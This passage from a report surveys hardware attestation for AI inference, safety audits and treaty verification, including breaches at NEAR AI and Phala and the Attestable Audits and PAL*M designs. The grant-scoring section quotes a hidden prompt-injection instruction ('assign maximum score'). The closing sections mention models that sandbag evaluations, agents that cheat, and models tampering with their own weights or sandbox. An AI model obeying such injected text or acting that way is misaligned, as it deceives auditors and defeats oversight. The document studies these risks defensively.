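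Flaws in the measured software can also expose prompts. NEAR AI, another of these hosts, ran the SGLang server without an administrator password. According to Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026), an attacker reached the server through a second flaw, in NEAR AI's own proxy, and ran malicious code. NEAR AI acknowledges in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that on November 8 the intruder could have watched requests in progress, including those in confidential mode. The flaws were in the declared software, so its launch measurements would still have matched.

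Few outsiders look for such flaws. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, zkSecurity's 2025 audit of dstack, a component that NEAR AI and Phala both use. Volunteers have reviewed much of the rest. One group noticed in August that the SGLang control routes had no password, but missed the two steps that the attacker later used. In four reviews, including Miller's own, reviewers missed a flaw in the encryption of Venice, a reseller, that would let an insider read answers.

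The table places the main services by what they give, as of December 5, 2026.

| Service | Protects the user's data | Protects the weights from the machine's operator | Shows the user which model ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ordinary API with ZDR | By policy only | Not part of the offer | No |
| OpenAI's Private Inference pilot | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic's research design | Yes | Yes | Not from the loader's measurement alone |
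| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Yes | Not its main purpose | The device checks the server software |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Yes, but hard to verify | Not its main purpose | Unclear |
| Meta's Private Processing | Yes | Not its main purpose | Shows that Meta has logged the model |
| Cohere's encrypted Model Vault | Yes | Unclear | Identifies the software; weights not listed |
| Phala's open-weight models | Yes | Unnecessary, as the weights are public | Only if the measurements cover the weights |
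| Phala's gateway to closed models | Only within the gateway | No | No |
| Chutes | Yes | Unnecessary for public weights | Shows the boot software and signing rules |

### Why more services don't offer it

Few providers offer attestation, and for the largest companies, hardware explains this better than the loss of speed does. That loss is probably too small to be the reason, at least for providers with well-adapted software. Small hosts can rent or buy confidential NVIDIA GPUs, but Anthropic said in April 2026 that it used more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. Anthropic's confidential inference design keeps the trusted part separate because not all accelerators fully support confidential computing. Anthropic also says that the features for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator aren't well established.

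Engineers' accounts give good evidence that frequent software changes make attestation harder. Anthropic wants to leave most of its server program outside the trusted part so that it can keep changing that code. At Chutes, each upgrade originally replaced the disk that held a machine's saved state, so Agar had to move that state to a separate encrypted disk and ensure that an interrupted upgrade could finish or be undone safely. Every release also needs new reference values and, ideally, a new review. Volunteers who reviewed every NEAR AI image released since July had to examine dozens.

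Serving a model from many machines adds work. Chutes coordinates hundreds of separate GPU clusters, and the management tools Agar tried were designed to have administrator access to all of them. That access could have exposed users' data, so Chutes built its own tools. On its machines without NVLink, encrypted transfers between GPUs were too slow to split a model across them, so each model had to fit on one GPU. Cohere and Chutes show that a company can overcome these difficulties, but neither says how much the work cost.

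Companies could also be reluctant to offer attestation because they want to keep their server software secret, and outsiders need the source code to interpret a measurement. Agar acknowledges that publishing the code lets attackers study the system. But a provider could let an auditor read the code privately, and there's little direct evidence that secrecy has stopped a large provider from offering attestation.

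Another plausible reason is that no law requires proof of which model ran, though nobody has tested how much this matters. The legal pressure buyers describe is mostly about data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that some companies in regulated industries couldn't use Anthropic's newest models because Anthropic kept their data for misuse monitoring, which would have required them to notify their own customers and rework contracts. Anthropic responded by letting customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts.

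Other large buyers have acted on privacy concerns. Kerner cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after it changed its retention policy. There is little similar evidence of customers demanding proof of which model produced a response, and the services mostly advertise privacy.

Usage figures also suggest weak demand. OpenRouter, a large API router, handles about 25 trillion tokens a day, and Miller estimates that TEE-based hosts carry at most 0.5% of them, or 125 billion. The estimate leaves out customers who go to those hosts directly, and it doesn't measure how many people would choose attestation if OpenAI or Anthropic offered it for the models they already use.

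### Did the November 2026 leaks change demand?

On November 19, 2026, the security company Dragos published Moore's *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), which reported that three inference providers had been breached and that others had ignored zero data retention (ZDR) settings. Over several months, Dragos researchers had sent about two million prompts to AI services. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that each prompt contained a unique web address and fake login details for an empty Amazon cloud account. If anyone tried to use the details, the researchers could tell which prompt had leaked.

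OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew the zero data retention (ZDR) label from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) links to notices from Novita, Phala and Together. Kang reports that the software company Notion said Fireworks AI had kept its data despite a ZDR contract. MiniMax also acknowledged that its security system had saved links from prompts and opened them later.

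These failures concern data, and none shows that a provider swapped models. But OpenRouter is checking whether providers secretly forward requests to third parties, which could affect privacy and which model runs. It also plans regular tests with planted secrets and stricter validation before an endpoint regains the ZDR label. It doesn't mention requiring attestation.

The attacker who breached Phala got in through its monitoring dashboard and reached a server that Phala was running in a developer mode, which bypassed the TEE's protection. Miller argues that a correctly configured TEE should have stopped the attack. A customer who required valid evidence before sending a prompt should have been able to avoid a server in that mode, but only if the evidence showed that the mode was on.

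There's no clear evidence so far that the leaks increased demand for attestation. Cohere launched its encrypted service two months before the leaks, and OpenAI had already introduced the plan behind Private Inference on September 29. The only change in traffic that Miller reports is a drop. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, and after November 11 it sent none.

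## Attestation in safety audits and regulation

A safety auditor who tests a company's model through its ordinary API has to send the company the test questions. If the questions leak into the next model's training data, that model may score well only because it has seen them. Running the model on the auditor's own machines would avoid this, but few companies will hand over weights that a rival would want to copy. The usual compromise is a contract and a promise not to log prompts. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, object that this still depends on trust, and cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, argue that outside evaluation can't work well unless it protects both sides' secrets.

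When an auditor publishes a score for a company's model, people outside the company can't tell whether the model behind the API is the one the auditor tested.

### Attestable Audits: linking a test to the deployed model

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure for both problems. The auditor and a regulator first agree on a test program and a set of questions. The audit then runs as follows:

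1. A TEE starts from a published software image, generates a key pair and issues an attestation that includes the public key.
2. The company checks the attestation and sends its weights, encrypted so that only this TEE can read them. The auditor sends the test program and questions in the same way.
3. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the test program and the model's code from interfering with anything else, and releases a single overall score.
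4. The TEE hashes the weights, and hashes the test program together with the questions. It publishes an attestation linking both hashes to the score in a public log, then shuts down.

When the company later deploys the model, a new TEE downloads the audit's attestation and includes it in its own attestation. It hashes the weights the company loads and stops if they differ from the audited ones. Each answer comes with an attestation covering the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit score. The user can compare this with the log without seeing the weights or the audit questions, but has to trust the regulator's judgement that the questions were good.

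According to the main text, the audit's attestation binds the score to the hashes, but in the pseudocode the TEE signs only the hashes. If a developer followed the pseudocode literally, someone could change the score without invalidating the signature.

The prototype used AWS Nitro Enclaves, so its users have to trust Amazon. It ran Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries) and ToxicChat (messages that may provoke a toxic reply).

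| | Enclave with 4 CPU cores | 4 CPU cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct MMLU answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues give no total running time, but at these speeds 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU. The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is for a CPU without an enclave, compared with the GPU.

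Most of the delay came from using a CPU, since the enclave itself reduced speed by only about 10%. Schnabl and colleagues expected a confidential GPU to reduce the overhead to about fivefold. That estimate now looks pessimistic, because well-adapted software runs only a few percent slower on NVIDIA's newer GPUs in confidential mode.

The procedure also allows a company to have a compressed copy audited and then deploy the full model. A TEE does the compression and attests that the copy came from the original. The attestation doesn't show that the two behave alike, and in the prototype the 4-bit model scored noticeably lower on MMLU than the 16-bit one, though their context lengths also differed. A regulator would do better to require testing of the version that customers will use.

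### Tests with real secrets

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a 2024 trial by Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for working with private data. The trial ran on an H100 but used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset in place of real secrets. The participants, all on the same call, took 28 minutes to agree on the computation and run it. Moving the data and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

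In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind test of a proprietary model with secret questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran in a TDX virtual machine with one H100 on Google Cloud. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

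Each side also had code to keep private. An auditor wants to confirm that the company's code can't send the questions out of the TEE, but that code may contain trade secrets. OpenMined's software lets the company hide parts of it, provided those parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The auditor can hide parts of its test program in the same way.

Outsiders couldn't fully verify Gemini's software. Rewriting it to use only open-source functions would have taken too long, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the operating system builds, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

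Google therefore owned the model, ran the machine and took part in checking it. The arrangement should keep prompts from ending up in ordinary logs and then in training data, which is an improvement over relying on a contract. It's much weaker evidence that a company determined to read the prompts couldn't do so. Using a separate cloud company and an independent verifier would strengthen that evidence. The pilot also had no step for checking the deployed model, so Gemini's API customers can't use it to confirm that they are getting the model that was tested.

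Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could also stop a model that tampers with its own weights or sandbox, because the hash would no longer match. That would require measuring the system continuously as it runs, since launch measurements don't change afterwards.

NIST's *Announcement* (2026) reports that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026 to develop confidential evaluations.

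### PAL*M: attesting how a company made a model

A regulator may also want to know which data a company trained its model on, or whether the company changed the model after the audit. PAL*M, the system from Chantasantitam and colleagues, produces evidence about such steps by running each one in a TDX virtual machine with an H100, hashing the inputs and outputs, and binding the hashes to a quote.

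Training data can be too large for the TEE's memory, so the program reads records from an ordinary disk as it needs them, usually in random order. As with weights on a disk, the operator could change a record after an initial hash, so PAL*M hashes each record as the program reads it. An ordinary running hash would give a different result for every reading order, so PAL*M uses a multiset hash, which multiplies the records' hashes together:

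MSH = h(record 1) × h(record 2) × … × h(record n), modulo a large prime

Suppose three records have the hashes 5, 7 and 3, and the prime is 101. In any order, their product is 105, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 101. If the operator replaces the second record with one whose hash is 8, the product is 120 and the remainder is 19. PAL*M also includes each record's requested position in its hash, so the operator can't supply record 9 when the program asks for record 2. The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime.

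The table shows how long each step took inside the TEE, with and without PAL*M's measurements. When a step used a dataset, the program read it from disk.

| Step | What the evidence links together | Without PAL*M | With PAL*M | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing 1% of BookCorpus, a large collection of books | Original and prepared data | 236 s | 379 s | 60% |
| Calculating statistics on all of BookCorpus | Data and statistics | 332 min | 577 min | 74% |
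| Training GPT-2 | Data, settings, model design and trained model | 401 min | 425 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B | Original model, data, settings and new model | 362 min | 370 min | 2% |
| Quantizing Llama 3.1 8B | Original and compressed models | 774 s | 813 s | 5% |
| Testing Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU | Model, questions and score | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| Answering 50 chat prompts with Llama 3.1 8B | Model, conversation and answers | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |
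| Answering one prompt with Llama 3.1 8B | Model, prompt and answer | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues claim an overhead below 11% for common operations. Their percentages are lower than those in the table because they divide the added time by the total time, which includes the overhead. Even by that calculation, the overhead slightly exceeds 11% for the MMLU test and the chat session.

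When the data fit in memory, PAL*M could hash them once, which removed almost all of the overhead. Calculating the BookCorpus statistics then took only 0.02% longer.

In the one-prompt test, almost all the extra time went into hashing 15 gigabytes of weights, which took about 27 seconds. A service that hashes the weights once at start-up wouldn't have to repeat this. At the same speed, hashing Llama 3.1 405B at 8 bits per parameter would take about 12 minutes.

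A regulator can chain these pieces of evidence. For example, one attestation could show that a company fine-tuned a model on a certain dataset, and another that the resulting model gave a certain answer. But if the dataset is secret, someone the regulator trusts has to inspect it and vouch for its hash, as with closed weights. PAL*M is also a long way from covering the training of a leading model. The only model it trains from scratch has 124 million parameters, and it leaves training across many machines to future work.

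### Grant applications and medical algorithms

Public agencies that use AI to make decisions face a similar conflict between secrecy and accountability. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers a research funder that uses a language model to help score proposals. Publishing the model and scoring rules would let applicants tailor their proposals to the model, but keeping them secret would make it hard for a rejected applicant to check that the funder followed its own rules.

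In Bicakci's design, the agency publishes hashes of the approved model, scoring rules and prompt before the competition. For each proposal, it hashes the original file, then strips out hidden text that might contain instructions to the model, such as "assign maximum score", and records anything suspicious. A TEE scores the cleaned text and signs a record containing:

- the hashes of the original file, the cleaned text and the model's full input
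- the measurements of the model and scoring rules
- the score with its written justification, and the time

An applicant can check that the first hash matches the file they sent, and an appeals board can check the measurements against the published list. The board would also have to repeat the cleaning, because it happens outside the TEE and the agency could otherwise remove a proposal's best paragraph undetected. The agency might also score a proposal five times and keep the score it preferred, unless the log recorded every run.

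Bicakci has not built a prototype and stresses that attestation can't show that a score is fair. A human review panel would still make the final decision.

Medicine already has working systems for testing AI models confidentially. In August 2026, Google Cloud and MLCommons, the industry group behind AILuminate, launched a confidential version of MedPerf (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*). It tests medical AI models on real patient data without exposing the data to the developer or the model's code to the hospital. An earlier platform for validating clinical algorithms began in 2020 as a collaboration between the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and several technology companies, and became a start-up called BeeKeeperAI (UCSF, *Fostering health AI development with confidential computing*). These systems help with the test itself, but a hospital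 that buys an algorithm would still need a separate check that it received the version that passed.

### Checking compliance with AI rules and treaties

Governments could use attestation to check that companies, or other countries, follow rules on AI. A treaty might, for example, require certain safety tests before anyone deploys a powerful model widely. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work of verification into four tasks:

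1. Confirm that declared models and outputs came from the declared code and data.
2. Confirm that those models, code and data have the required properties, such as an acceptable score on a safety test.
3. Account for all the computing in known data centres.
4. Establish that nobody has hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could break the rules.

Attestation is well suited to showing inspectors which program trained a model and how the model scored, because they could learn both without taking a copy of it. But a quote, the signed report that the hardware produces, covers only the machine it came from. A country could attest a permitted training run in one building and carry out a forbidden one next door, and all its quotes would be valid.

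Baker and colleagues respond by combining several kinds of evidence. Besides security features in the chips, they propose devices that record the traffic between chips, so that inspectors can look for undeclared work. Inspectors could also use sensors such as power meters to estimate the total computing a site has done. Further evidence would come from whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies.

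Suppose inspectors know that a data centre has 10,000 chips, and its power use suggests that all of them were busy for 30 days. That makes 300,000 chip-days. If the declared jobs account for only 240,000, the owner has to explain the other 60,000.

This works only for sites that inspectors know about. They could look for hidden sites by comparing the chips they have counted with records of how many the country has made or bought. Baker and colleagues also suggest using satellite images. Small sites are harder to find, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists advances in distributed training among the main difficulties. It still describes verification of many agreements as likely to be feasible, even at short notice, given enough political will and some cooperation from the countries involved.

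Attestation is less trustworthy between rival states than between a company and its customers, because each state has physical access to its own machines and at least one may have to rely on a chip maker in the other's territory. Baker and colleagues list open research problems that include comparing a scanned chip with its published design and developing small computing clusters that both sides can guard. They expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, whereas whistleblower programmes could start with little preparation.

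*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that TEEs are currently better suited to limited checks on one GPU than to training a frontier model. Blackwell's support for eight GPUs raises that limit, but Baker and colleagues are concerned with projects that use thousands of chips for months. Attestation will therefore probably be useful for testing finished models well before it can cover their training.

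*Auditor in a box* proposes running the auditor itself in a TEE. The auditor, an open-source language model, would repeatedly check a company's internal practices, and outsiders could verify which auditor had run and what it was told to look for. The company would worry less about an inspector prying, but it might still mislead the auditor by choosing which records to show it.

### What a valid audit certificate leaves unproved

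An attested score can be correct but still be a poor measure of safety. In the Attestable Audits prototype, the 4-bit model gave 12 toxic replies to 500 prompts, according to an automatic classifier. Attestation can confirm that count, but not that the classifier recognises every harmful reply or that toxic language is the danger that matters. The sample is also small. Even if the model had given no toxic replies, its true rate on similar prompts could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or 6,000 in a million.

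The developer may also choose which results the public sees. Trask and colleagues cite a study in which one company tested 27 private versions of its models on a public leaderboard and published the best version's score. A TEE can't prevent this, because the operator can stop an unwelcome result from reaching the log. One remedy would be to register every audit before it starts, so that a missing result would be obvious.

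A deployed model with the same weights as the tested one may still behave differently, because it may use tools it didn't have in the test or hold much longer conversations. Even if the attestation evidence covers these new settings, the auditor can't tell from it how the model behaves under them.

A model might also recognise a test and behave differently. Keeping the questions secret stops a developer from training on them, but the model may still recognise them by their style. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. AI agents can cheat in other ways, and NIST advises evaluators to actively look for it. In each case the hardware could be sound, the weights identical and the score genuine, so auditors would have to study the model's behaviour to find the problem.
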